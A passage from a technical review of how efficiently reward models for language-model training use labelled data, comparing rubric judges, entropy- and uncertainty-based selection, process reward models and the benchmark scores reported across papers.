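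These gains are probably real, because five runs with different samples of pairs gave standard deviations of at most 0.4 points on each benchmark. Qwen3-32B gained 3.8 points from criteria it had written itself, so the improvement does not require a stronger teacher. Putting five raw preference pairs in the 8-billion-parameter judge's prompt lowered its average to 79.3, so the judge made better use of a summary of the pairs than of the pairs themselves.

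A weaker backbone better tests whether the rubric can replace millions of pairs. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 59.4 as an untrained judge and 61.8 with the rubric. Skywork's scalar model with the same backbone, trained on 40 million pairs, averaged 90.9, about 29 points higher than the judge with the rubric. Qwen3-8B's tie with Skywork's Qwen model is therefore due far more to what Qwen3-8B had learned before the experiment than to the 70 well-chosen pairs.

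### Whether human criteria are few and repetitive

To explain their result, Xie and colleagues propose that a small set of criteria governs human preferences, so most of a dataset repeats the same principles. Their main evidence is the point at which the method stopped finding new criteria.

The method measures variety with a quantity called the coding rate. It converts each criterion into a vector (an embedding) that represents its meaning, and computes

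C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² n) ),

where the columns of E are the n embeddings, I is the identity matrix and ε is 0.5. C is larger when the criteria differ from one another than when they repeat the same idea. The method adds whichever criterion increases C most and stops adding when the increase falls below 0.002. The search as a whole ends after two batches with almost no gain.

This formula levels off regardless of what criteria people use. Suppose that all n criteria are unrelated and that each embedding has length 1, as is common. Then EᵀE is the identity matrix, and C = (n/2) log(1 + 4/n). C is 0.80 for one criterion and 1.94 for 60, and it never exceeds 2. Once there are about 42 criteria, adding another unrelated one raises C by less than 0.002. The method would therefore stop within a few dozen criteria even if human preferences depended on thousands.

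The gain in the experiment fell below zero in the sixth batch, which indicates that the criteria overlap somewhat, because unrelated criteria would have kept it slightly positive. But overlap in wording is only indirect evidence about accuracy. Measuring the judge's accuracy after 10, 70 and 700 pairs would show much more directly whether the remaining pairs improved it.

Other results support the explanation better. The 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6 with rubrics from HelpSteer3 and 84.4 with rubrics from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. In their work on CDRRM, Liu and colleagues examined an earlier rubric dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria. When they deleted some of the criteria at random and retrained, validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points.

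However, different data would also give similar results if the pairs hardly mattered. Qwen3-32B's earlier training had presumably already covered people's preference for accurate, clear answers that follow instructions. Asking the model to write a general rubric without any pairs would separate the two explanations, but Xie and colleagues report no such test. Their closest comparison uses a prompt that experts wrote for another benchmark. This prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter judge's score on RewardBench 2 from 74.4 to 78.9, more than two thirds of the gain from the learned rubric, but lowered its score on RewardBench by 7 points.

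A criterion that is easy to state can also be hard to apply. "Be factually accurate" covers a vast number of preferences, but only a judge that knows the facts can use it. When the researchers applied their five headings one at a time, the judge agreed with the preference labels in only 59% to 68% of the cases where it saw a difference. Even if the list of headings is short, most of the difficulty may be in interpreting and weighing them for a particular prompt. This would fit Yao and colleagues' finding that scalar models used more features as their training data grew.

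### Rubrics that depend only on the prompt

CDRRM writes a new rubric after seeing the answers, and Auto-Rubric uses one list of criteria for every prompt. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) falls between the two. Its generator writes a rubric for each prompt without seeing the answers, so it cannot tailor the criteria to favor one of them, and developers can reuse the rubric for any number of answers to that prompt.

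The generator still learns from comparisons. To create its training data, the researchers showed GPT-4.1-mini a prompt with the preferred and rejected answers. The model listed "hard rules", taken directly from the prompt, and "principles", generalized from the differences between the answers. For example, if the better answer correctly called Zeus a myth, the model would have to turn that observation into a general principle about accuracy. Another model then used the rubric to judge the pair, and the researchers discarded the rubric if that model chose the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B to write rubrics and another to judge with them.

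Untuned Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a rubric and then judge, averaged 57.7 over ten tests. The trained system averaged 70.1, or 73.0 with a majority of five votes. On a medical benchmark, the score rose from 51.8 to 68.3. The commercial models that produced the training data averaged 71.3 when they did the whole task, so the trained system nearly matched them. This looks largely like successful imitation, although the trained system beat the commercial models on a few tests of instruction following.

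About half of the 12.4-point gain comes from two sections of RewardBench 2. Without them, the gain is 7.4 points. On one of the two, which tests precise instruction following, the untuned model scored 8.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A score that low suggests that something in the procedure systematically lowered it, such as a fixed preference for answers in one position. The researchers also turned thinking off for their trained system and presumably for the untuned one, which probably lowered the untuned model's scores, as seems to have happened with CDRRM.

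The experiment includes no version of Qwen3-8B trained on the same pairs with labels alone, and no learning curve. The 12.4 points therefore reflect the labels and the teachers' judgements as well as the rubrics. A comparison without fine-tuning better isolates the effect of the rubrics. The commercial judge averaged 64.9 by itself and 71.3 with rubrics. More than two thirds of this improvement came from the same two sections, and the judge's accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 10 points. Rubrics seem most useful when a prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook.

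### Rubric judgements without written reasoning

All the judges described so far write something before their verdict, except the scalar models of Ye and colleagues, which read another model's writing. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) removes the writing altogether. Its model chooses which level of a rubric an answer meets, for example on a scale from 1 to 5 with a description of each level.

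RubriX uses Qwen3-8B as an encoder, which converts text into a vector instead of continuing it. One vector represents the conversation, the answer and the criterion, and each level description gets a vector of its own. After two small networks f and g have transformed these vectors, the model gives level k the score

s_k = 100 × cos( f(x), g(ℓ_k) ),

where x is the vector for the answer and its context, ℓ_k is the vector for the level description, and cos measures how closely their directions match. The probabilities of the levels are proportional to e^(s_k). Training rewards a high probability for the correct level and penalises distant errors more than near misses.

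The researchers took at most 25 examples per criterion from public datasets, to prevent a few common criteria from dominating. The training set still contains 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria, with 8,039 of the examples coming from a private, machine-written set that was not capped. If the five levels are equally common, each label can also carry up to 2.3 bits of information, more than twice as much as a preference label.

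On criteria that did not appear in training, RubriX picked the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for Qwen3-8B prompted as a judge with thinking off. RubriX generalised well to new criteria, but more than 90% of the test judgements came from the two sources that also supplied most of the training data. Results on eight sets of human labels were mixed. The untrained Qwen judge was more accurate than RubriX on student essays and on counting errors in legal answers. RubriX was better at ranking health answers, and the two were about equal at ranking summaries by factual consistency.

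These results suggest that a judge can learn from few examples per criterion without writing out its reasoning. A model that produces no text learned to apply criteria it had never seen. It was given an explicit description of what to look for, which lets it share what it learns across thousands of criteria. An ordinary scalar model has to infer those criteria from the labels. Some of the efficiency that researchers attribute to reasoning may therefore come from having the criterion stated, whether or not the judge states it.

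Reasoning may still matter for writing the level descriptions, which can take as much thought as judging the answers when the kind of prompt is new. It may also matter for criteria that require the judge to work something out, such as whether a proof is valid, because comparing two vectors seems poorly suited to that. Paramasivam and Rajkumar did not compare RubriX with a thinking judge, train it on different amounts of data, or train a version without the level descriptions. Training a version without the descriptions would be particularly useful, because it would measure how many labelled examples a written criterion replaces when the model does no reasoning of its own.

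## Experiments that select examples or label single steps

A developer can choose which examples to label or train on, or label each step of an answer, instead of adding text to each label. Neither approach requires a reward model that generates text, but most recent experiments combine them with written reasoning.

### Which label would teach the most

A reward model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly with confidence, so active learning uses the model's current uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. For example, a reward model might have three output layers, or "heads", on one backbone, each estimating the probability that answer A is better than answer B.

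| Pair | Estimates of the three heads | Average | Entropy of the average | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.14 bits | 0 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.99 bits | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.99 bits | 0.31 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is, from 0 for certainty to 1 bit for a coin toss. Pairs 2 and 3 have the same entropy for different reasons. On pair 2 the heads all predict a close call, perhaps because people are split, so one more label would settle little. On pair 3 the heads disagree, so at most one can be right, and a label would help correct the others. A developer who can afford only one label should probably buy the one for pair 3.

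A rule that selects pairs the model gets wrong will select pairs that raters mislabeled as well as pairs that show gaps in the model's knowledge. If a rater picks B on pair 1 by mistake, the training strength is 0.98, compared with 0.02 for a correct label, so one wrong label has as much strength as 49 correct ones. Skywork's error-driven retrieval was partly protected because people had checked the labels used to identify errors.

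### Keeping the pairs a model is sure about

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models*, kept the pairs with the lowest entropy, the reverse of active learning. Their 7-billion-parameter model judges answers to questions about images. They first fine-tuned it on 100,000 reasoning traces written by a stronger model, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, that did not see the labels. They discarded any pair for which the stronger model failed to reach the label in three attempts.

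For reinforcement learning they had 17,000 difficult pairs, including some that GPT-4o had needed several attempts to judge correctly. They ran the fine-tuned model on each pair, measured the entropy of the token that names the better answer, and kept the 2,500 pairs with the lowest values. They then trained on those pairs for 20 epochs (full passes), going from low to high entropy each time. The results on a benchmark called VL-RewardBench were:

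| Reinforcement learning data | Reasoning | Hallucination | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 74.2 | 58.6 | 69.3 |
| All 17,000 pairs | 68.8 | 76.5 | 54.7 | 71.4 |
| 2,500 random pairs | 66.9 | 75.0 | 53.0 | 69.8 |
| 2,500 lowest-entropy pairs, unsorted | 84.5 | 68.5 | 58.6 | 71.1 |
| 2,500 lowest-entropy pairs, sorted | 88.3 | 76.5 | 60.2 | 77.2 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,247 questions, which gives each overall score a standard error of about 1.3 points. The model trained on selected but unsorted pairs got three fewer questions right than the one trained on the full dataset and 17 more than the one trained on random pairs. Either difference could be due to chance. The clear lead appeared only when the researchers also sorted the pairs. They don't say whether the random and full-data runs used the same order, or how many epochs the full-data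 run lasted. Twenty passes over 2,500 pairs is 50,000 training examples, counting repeats, nearly three times as many as in one pass over the full dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing pairs.

The experiment gives better evidence about which pairs to avoid. Training on 2,500 pairs with medium entropy gave a score of 68.0, and training on the 2,500 with the highest entropy gave 69.0, both slightly below the score without reinforcement learning. Choosing the pairs that the model most often got wrong gave 68.6. Yang and colleagues attribute these results to ambiguous pairs and labelling errors. Correctly labelled pairs that were too hard would produce the same pattern, and checking some of the labels by hand would help to distinguish these explanations.

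Low-entropy pairs probably worked here because the pool was already difficult. In an ordinary pool, the lowest-entropy pairs may be easy ones that the model always gets right, and training on them would waste compute.

The saving is also smaller when the fine-tuning stage is included, because the whole recipe used 102,500 examples instead of 117,000, a reduction of 12%. The experiment saved no labelling work, since all 17,000 pairs already had labels. The method could save some in principle, because measuring entropy does not require labels.

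### Many judgements from one label

A developer with few labels can also reuse each one. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on examples of step-by-step reasoning, then had it judge each labelled pair several times, with varied prompts and without seeing the label. They graded each judgement by whether it matched the label and by its perplexity, which is low when the model assigns its own wording a high probability. A correct judgement scored 2 if its perplexity was low and 1 if it was high, while a wrong one scored −2 if its perplexity was low and −1 if it was high.

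Training then compares every correct judgement of a pair with every wrong one. Two correct and three wrong judgements give six comparisons. The training method is a version of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better text in each comparison more probable relative to the worse one. Each comparison has the weight

w = log(1 + e^(α|g⁺ − g⁻|)),

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the two grades and α is a constant.

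This amounts to uncertainty-based selection. If the model judges a pair correctly with probability p, five judgements produce 20p(1 − p) comparisons on average, which is five when p is 0.5 and about 0.4 when p is 0.98.

All six comparisons depend on the same label, so if it is wrong, they are all reversed and the model's most confident correct judgements are graded −2. Label accuracy therefore matters more when labels are reused.

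Zhao and colleagues trained one model on 3,000 pairs chosen for quality from Skywork's 80,000, and apparently another on 3,000 medical pairs:

| Model | RewardBench | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained baseline | 65.0 | 62.9 | 66.4 | 51.0 |
| Scalar, 3,000 pairs | 61.2 | 46.7 | 44.2 | 68.0 |
| GFRIEND, 3,000 pairs | 80.4 | 72.4 | 72.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 80.1 | 72.2 | 69.6 | 81.0 |

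GFRIEND improved greatly over its untrained baseline, and the medical result is interesting because medical labels are expensive. But the scalar model is a poor comparison because it did worse than guessing on two of the tests, which suggests a problem with its training or a mismatch between its data and those tests. Hong and colleagues' scalar model, also built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone, scored 78.1 on RewardBench with 6,000 pairs.

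Zhao and colleagues claim that GFRIEND matches models trained on large datasets, but their results tables include no scalar model trained on all 80,000 Skywork pairs. An appendix chart shows how several methods perform as the data grows, and they conclude from it only that GFRIEND leads early on.

In one of their tests, replacing the weighted version of DPO with ordinary DPO lowered accuracy from 83.9% to 66.2%, slightly below the scalar model's 68.5%. Such a large drop is hard to explain, because with the grades above, the largest weight is less than twice the smallest, whatever the value of α. Repeated runs would show whether such mild reweighting does add almost 18 points.

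### Labelling each step of a solution

A label can also carry more information. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a process reward model as one that scores every step of a chain of reasoning instead of giving one score at the end. Suppose a fraction equals 2/5 and its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, x. A solution sets up x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, rewrites it as 5x = 2(3x − 7), expands this to 5x = 6x − 7 and concludes that x = 7. Checking the final answer shows only that it is wrong (x should be 14), while step labels mark the first two steps correct and the third incorrect.

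Labelling usually stops at the first error, because correctness is hard to define for steps that build on a mistake. In a four-step solution, the first error can be in any of the steps or absent, which gives five possible labels. The label therefore carries up to 2.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for marking the final answer right or wrong. In practice it carries less, because most steps are correct.

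Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two kinds of label at OpenAI. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, using a larger reward model in place of human labellers. At every data size, the models trained on step labels were better at choosing the best of 500 solutions. The researchers also released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human step labels on solutions to mathematics problems.

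Human step labels are expensive. *FreePRM* (2025) describes two automatic alternatives, which are inferring step labels from final answers and asking a language model to judge each step. A common way to do the first is to generate several continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" to mean a model that predicts the chance of reaching the right answer from a given step. A wrong step can still lead to the right answer if a later step corrects it, so labels based on this chance can differ from labels based on whether the step is correct.

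### A thousand written checks

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, a process reward model that writes out a check of each step before judging it. To produce the training data, they had the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview check solutions from PRM800K. They kept only the checks whose verdict on every step matched the human label, and stopped when they had 1,000.

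They describe this as 1% of the labels in PRM800K, which is roughly right. The 1,000 checks cover 8,099 steps, or 1.1% of the 712,000 labels they used to train a comparison model. That count excludes labels used only to reject bad checks. When they ran the same process on the whole dataset, 98,000 solutions produced 65,000 usable checks. At that rate, 1,000 checks would take about 1,500 solutions with 11,000 labels, or 1.5% of the 712,000.

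The comparison model had the same backbone but gave each step a score without writing anything. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematics solutions. This is among the strongest evidence that written reasoning can replace labels, because the labels came from one source and the comparison model had about 88 times as many. But ThinkPRM also started from a backbone that could already check mathematics. These are its scores on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench, where random guessing gives 39.1:

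| Model | Score | Outputs without a usable verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, untrained, asked for a yes or no | 72.8 | 13.3% |
| 14B, untrained, asked for the first wrong step | 77.7 | 17.0% |
| 14B, after 1,000 checks | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| 1.5B, untrained, asked for a yes or no | 5.0 | 51.4% |
| 1.5B, after 1,000 checks | 76.3 | 1.4% |

A better prompt alone gave the larger model about a third of the gain that training did. Many of the untrained models' outputs looped, ran out of space or solved the problem instead of checking the solution. Training on 1,000 examples probably taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model mainly to finish a check and give a verdict. It is unlikely to have learned olympiad mathematics from so few examples.

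The step labels still mattered. Khalifa and colleagues trained a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on either 65,000 checks that agreed with every step label or 128,000 whose final verdict only had to agree with whether the answer was correct. The smaller set produced a clearly better reward model. Training on 65,000 checks instead of 1,000 also helped the model choose better solutions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but somewhat lowered its accuracy outside mathematics.

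With 1,000 checks, ThinkPRM beat the comparison model outside mathematics, by 8 points on 86 physics problems and 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. Those leads amount to only about seven and nine problems.

### Choosing which solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues also tested active learning on step labels. They used a small reward model to score 1,000 solutions per problem, and mostly selected solutions that it rated highly but that reached the wrong final answer. Each of these must contain a mistake that the model had missed. They estimated from the slopes of fitted lines that this selection method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as uniform sampling. The largest selected dataset performed slightly below the trend, perhaps because it included a fifth of the available solutions and so was less varied. Retraining the selecting model as labels came in was unstable and brought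 no improvement.

ActPRM does not require a known final answer. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a set of heads like those in the worked case above. They selected a solution if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average confidence was below 0.95 or their estimates had a standard deviation above 0.005. QwQ-32B then labelled the selected solutions. ActPRM uses uncertainty about single steps to choose whole solutions, not to request labels for single steps.

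On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM reached the full-data score on ProcessBench (0.673) with half the labels, a data-equivalence ratio of about 2. Random selection with the same number of labels scored 3.3% lower. Selecting by disagreement or low confidence alone worked less well than selecting by both.

Duan and colleagues then applied the method to 1,061,763 solutions and kept 563,030, or 53% (their abstract says 60%). The resulting model scored 0.750, compared with 0.743 for UniversalPRM and 0.735 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Based on how much text they estimate the labelling models generated, they report that labelling took 20% as much compute as for UniversalPRM and 6% as much as for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Discarding 47% of the solutions reduces compute by a factor of only 1.9, so most of the five-fold and roughly seventeen-fold savings must come from using less compute to label each solution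 or from other differences between the projects.

A fairer test compared 256,000 solutions from the selected set with 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool, using the same model to label both. The selected solutions gave consistently better results, even though about half of the random ones would also have passed the filter.

Uncertainty is a worse guide for selecting examples when labels are noisy. In *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 565,096 solutions to problems with images. Each step's label came from 16 continuations, and the step counted as correct if at least one reached the right answer. Under this rule, a mistake that the model recovers from 5% of the time would be labeled correct 56% of the time.

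Their analysis shows how such errors hide the useful examples. Let q be the probability that a step is correct, according to an ideal model, and η the share of labels that are flipped at random. The average squared size of the training update is proportional to

(1 − 4η) q(1 − q) + η.

With clean labels (η = 0), uncertain steps produce the largest updates. At η = 0.25 the first term disappears, so all steps produce updates of the same average size. For a step that is certainly correct, the whole update then comes from wrong labels.

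Li and colleagues therefore looked for solutions that contained both correct and incorrect steps, and whose "correct" steps often led to the right answer. The 10% of the data chosen this way matched the full dataset and did 4.1% better, in relative terms, than a random 10%. Choosing the quarter of solutions with the lowest success rates worked less well than favouring mixed solutions, although the two sets had similar shares of incorrect steps. As in Yang and colleagues' experiment, every example already had a label, so the saving was in training compute.

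### Whether the savings carry over to taste and style

Mathematics suits these methods unusually well because a wrong final answer means the solution contains an error, and people who check a step carefully should usually agree on whether it is correct. An essay or a condolence letter has no final answer to check. Raters could mark single sentences, but whether a joke is a fault depends on the rest of the text and on the reader.

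The evidence outside mathematics is mixed. Yang and colleagues' final model gained about 25 points over its fine-tuned version on reasoning questions, but less than 2 points, or about three questions, on general ones. GFRIEND improved on chat prompts, from 85.5 to 91.9 on RewardBench's easier section and from 41.6 to 62.7 on the harder one, though the harder section's starting score was below chance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that active selection gave little or no benefit over random sampling when preference pairs trained a language model directly. That study tested only one selection strategy and did not train reward models, but its result is a reason not to assume that uncertainty always identifies useful pairs.

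High entropy may be the correct result for matters of taste. If 60% of users prefer a concise answer and 40% a detailed one, a perfect model's prediction has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Selecting low-entropy pairs would discard this pair as if it were noise, and the reward model would learn mostly from cases where nearly everyone agrees. Active learning that relied on entropy alone would instead keep requesting labels for a question with no single answer.

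Asking several people to rate a pair the model is uncertain about would help, because if they agree, the model probably has something to learn, and if they split, the pair reflects a real difference in taste. But collecting three ratings per pair would cancel the two- to threefold saving that active learning has shown in mathematics.

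## Comparing sample counts across published models

The largest data savings that researchers attribute to reasoning come from comparing models from different papers. Zhang and colleagues report that their Mix-GRM averaged 75.1 on five benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning on 9,000 examples. In the same table, FARE-8B averaged 75.9 after training on about 2.5 million samples, roughly 278 times as many.

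The figure of 278 is not a data-equivalence ratio, because the two models differ in more than their reasoning and the number of samples. They share a backbone, Qwen3-8B-Base, which makes this a better comparison than most, but they differ in almost everything else, including what counts as a sample.

### What FARE's samples are

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, describe how a team at Salesforce built FARE to do five kinds of evaluation:

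- choosing the better of two answers
- finding the faulty step in a solution
- checking an answer against a reference answer
- deciding whether an answer is correct without a reference
- giving a single answer a score from 1 to 5

Only the first of the five tasks produces preference pairs, and it accounts for 33% of the data, or about 825,000 samples. The benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' table all test choices between answers. Counting only the pairs lowers the ratio from 278 to about 92, although the other four tasks may also have helped the model learn to compare answers.

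The samples are not fully independent. About 1.4 million come from existing datasets labeled by people and strong language models, and the team made the rest. For questions with a known answer, they collected up to 20 responses from 12 language models and graded them against the answer key. If 10 of the 20 are correct, one question can yield 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, all labeled using the same entry in the key. For tool use, they took a correct function call and inserted a mistake, such as an extra argument or a syntax error. Mix-GRM's data overlaps with this pool because both include examples from HelpSteer3, OffsetBias and what appears to be the same set of code preferences.

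FARE's reasoning traces come mostly from the model itself. The team first trained the backbone on evaluations by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They then gave FARE-8B 50,000 new samples at a time and had it write four evaluations of each. If any reached the correct judgement, they kept one of the correct ones at random; otherwise, they discarded the sample. They fine-tuned the model on what remained before moving on to the next 50,000.

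Mix-GRM learned from reasoning traces generated by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. A small model could plausibly learn as much from a few thousand examples by a much better judge as from a very large number of its own attempts, regardless of how the judge organises its reasoning.

### What the extra samples improved

Xu and colleagues also report scores for the model before its main training, and for Qwen3-8B in its ordinary post-trained form, prompted to judge with thinking off:

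| Benchmark | Starting model | Qwen3-8B, only prompted | FARE-8B | FARE-8B, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness | 60.5 | 64.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| RM-Bench | 78.1 | 79.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 |
| JudgeBench | 48.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| When2Call (tool use) | 59.7 | 64.8 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| ProcessBench (faulty steps) | 38.3 | 56.7 | 63.5 | 63.7 |

The post-trained Qwen3-8B, which had no reward-model training, slightly outperformed FARE-8B on PPE Correctness (the part of PPE with checkable answers) and RM-Bench. The team found that model hard to train further and started FARE-8B from the base version instead, so this is not quite a before-and-after comparison. FARE-8B scored 3.3 points higher than the base model on PPE Correctness and 1.1 higher on RM-Bench.

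FARE-8B gained much more on tasks that the five benchmarks don't cover. Its score rose by more than 20 points on When2Call, which tests how well a judge can tell when an assistant should use a tool, ask a question or refuse. The training data included preference pairs made for When2Call, which probably helped. FARE-8B's verdicts also became more consistent. On average across the pairwise tests, 82.3% stayed the same when the two answers were swapped, up from 72.6%. In FARE's evaluation, PPE and RM-Bench present each pair in only one order, so their scores don't directly measure this consistency.

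Zhang and colleagues' comparison therefore seems to leave out most of what FARE-8B learned from 2.5 million samples. FARE-8B is a poor example of what a general reward model can learn from 2.5 million ordinary preference pairs.

The starting model had a much larger effect on RM-Bench scores. The team trained FARE-20B from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B on the same data pool. It scored 90.5, 11.3 points above FARE-8B. The two starting models had already differed by 11.8 points.

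The last column of the table also complicates claims about reasoning. FARE-8B did better on all five benchmarks when the researchers told it to give only its verdict, without an explanation. They had trained it for this by deleting the explanations from 40% of the training examples it had judged correctly. FARE-20B usually did worse without explanations, so the result may be specific to the smaller model. But a comparison that requires FARE-8B to explain its verdicts probably understates the benefit of its training data.

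### How much of the saving comes from better reasoning

Mix-GRM had most of its apparent data efficiency before Zhang and colleagues changed the reasoning traces. Their baseline, trained on ordinary traces for the same 9,000 pairs, scored only 2.6 points below FARE-8B, and the structured traces raised the score by 1.8 points.

The data-equivalence ratio puts those 1.8 points in terms of data. If each doubling of the data adds s points, the ratio is

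k = 2^(1.8/s).

The older summarization and WebGPT projects found gains of about 1 to 1.8 points per doubling of the data. At 1 point per doubling, better reasoning would be equivalent to having about 3.5 times the data (k ≈ 3.5), so 9,000 examples with structured traces would match roughly 31,000 with ordinary ones. At 1.8 points, k is 2, and they would match roughly 18,000.

These figures are illustrative, because the slopes come from scalar models with older backbones and different tests. The 1.8-point improvement is also uncertain. The choice of test prompts gives it a standard error of about half a point, so it could easily be 0.8 or 2.8, which widens the range for k to between about 1.4 and 7.

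A more generous calculation treats FARE-8B as a later point on the ordinary-trace model's learning curve. Going from 9,000 samples to 2.5 million takes about 8.1 doublings, and the score rises by 2.6 points, or 0.32 per doubling. At that rate, a gain of 1.8 points would take about 49 times the data, or about 23 times if only FARE's pairs are counted. Both estimates assume that FARE's samples were of the same kind as the ordinary-trace model's, which they were not, and both are still far below the 278-fold difference in sample count.

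The choice of comparison model matters as much as the choice of slope. Zhang and colleagues' table also includes an older scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and lists its training data as 44,000 pairs. It averaged 76.5, higher than both FARE-8B and Mix-GRM's first stage. Mix-GRM's first stage scored 1.4 points lower with about a fifth of the data. Another model in the table, DeepSeek-GRM-16B, was trained on more than 1.4 million samples and averaged only 65.2. Sample counts hardly predict the ranking, so an author could get almost any ratio by choosing a different comparison model.

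The figure of 44,000 is doubtful. Liu and colleagues at Skywork call the dataset with the matching version number Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2, which suggests about 80,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues do not explain their lower figure. They may have counted a filtered subset or made a mistake. If the older Skywork model used 80,000 pairs, that is about nine times Mix-GRM's first-stage count instead of five.

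### Why one model has two scores

Scores are also hard to compare across papers because the same model often gets different scores on the same benchmark. For the older Skywork model, Zhang and colleagues report 72.4 on RM-Bench, 74.4 on RMB and 79.7 on RewardBench 2, while the Skywork team, who built it, report 64.7, 66.6 and 71.8. Each gap is nearly 8 points, three times the gap between FARE-8B and the ordinary-trace model.

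The published figures contain clues to the causes, which seem to differ for each benchmark.

For RMB, the Skywork team appear to average scores on ordinary pairs with scores on harder best-of-N questions, where the judge has to prefer the best answer to every alternative. Zhang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues probably report pairs alone. The Skywork team give the older model 58.7 on best-of-N, and averaging that with Zhang and colleagues' 74.4 gives 66.55, almost exactly the Skywork team's overall score. For the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1, the Skywork team's scores of 73.0 overall and 65.9 on best-of-N imply 80.1 on pairs, and Liu and colleagues list 80.0 in their CDRRM paper.

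For RewardBench 2, the difference seems to come from weighting. The benchmark's six sections range from 102 to 495 prompts. The Skywork team list section scores for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B that average 73.1 when weighted equally. Weighting them by the number of prompts gives 79.7, exactly Zhang and colleagues' figure. The listing has no version number and its average differs from 71.8, so it probably refers to an earlier release. If so, the row in Zhang and colleagues' table may combine scores from two versions of the model.

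The lower RM-Bench score may contain an error. In RM-Bench's easy setting, the better answer also has the more impressive style. In the normal setting the styles match, and in the hard setting the worse answer has the more impressive style. The Skywork team report scores of 70.5, 74.2 and 49.3 for the older model on the easy, normal and hard settings. It is the only model in their RM-Bench comparison that does worse on easy than on normal. In the CDRRM comparison, a Skywork model with the same name but no version number scored 89.0, 74.7 and 46.6. If the older model's easy score were 89, its average would be about 71, close to Zhang and colleagues' 72.4.

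Other models have similar discrepancies:

- FARE-8B scores 79.2 on RM-Bench in its developers' paper and 74.1 in Zhang and colleagues' table. The higher figure equals Mix-GRM's own score after fine-tuning. Using it would raise FARE-8B's average to 76.9, widening its lead from 0.8 points to 1.8.
- RubricRM-8B scores 74.0 on RM-Bench in Zhang and colleagues' table and 62.2 in the CDRRM comparison. Zhang and colleagues also report a score of 62.2 for this model on RM-Bench's chat section alone, so the CDRRM table may list a chat score as an overall one.
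- Qwen3-8B, judging without a rubric, scores 74.7 on RM-Bench in the CDRRM experiments and 79.9 in Xu and colleagues' work. With thinking on, it scored 86.9 in Xie and colleagues' experiments, higher than Mix-GRM after both training stages.

The Qwen3-8B scores span 12 points, although it is unclear whether the CDRRM version had any training. A difference of a point or two between papers is therefore weak evidence about training data, unless the same group has rerun both models.

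### A scalar model with 26 million pairs

Zhang and colleagues' table omits Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the most obvious comparison for testing their claim. It is a scalar model of the same size and model family as Mix-GRM, trained on 26 million curated pairs. Nobody has published scores for both models under the same setup, but the older Skywork model can serve as a common reference point because both papers include it.

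The table below gives the scores as printed, except in the last column. That column gives the newer Skywork model's scores, recalculated to match the methods Zhang and colleagues appear to have used, with only ordinary pairs for RMB and prompt weighting for RewardBench 2. The PPE score is the average of the benchmark's human-preference and correctness scores.

| Benchmark | Older Skywork (Zhang and colleagues) | Older Skywork (its developers) | Mix-GRM, both stages | New Skywork, as printed | New Skywork, recalculated |
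|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.9 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 93.7 | 93.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 79.7 | 71.8 | 77.5 | 78.2 | 84.3 |
| RM-Bench | 72.4 | 64.7 | 82.7 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| RMB | 74.4 | 66.6 | 80.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 |
| PPE | 61.7 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Average | 76.4 | 71.7 | 79.4 | 81.7 | 83.9 |

The printed scores put the newer Skywork model 2.3 points ahead of Mix-GRM. Using the older model as an anchor implies a lead of 7 points, since Mix-GRM beat it by 3 in one paper and the newer Skywork model beat it by 10 in the other. That is probably too large, because the anchor's low RM-Bench score inflates the newer model's improvement. The recalculated scores give a lead of about 4.5 points, which seems the most reasonable estimate.

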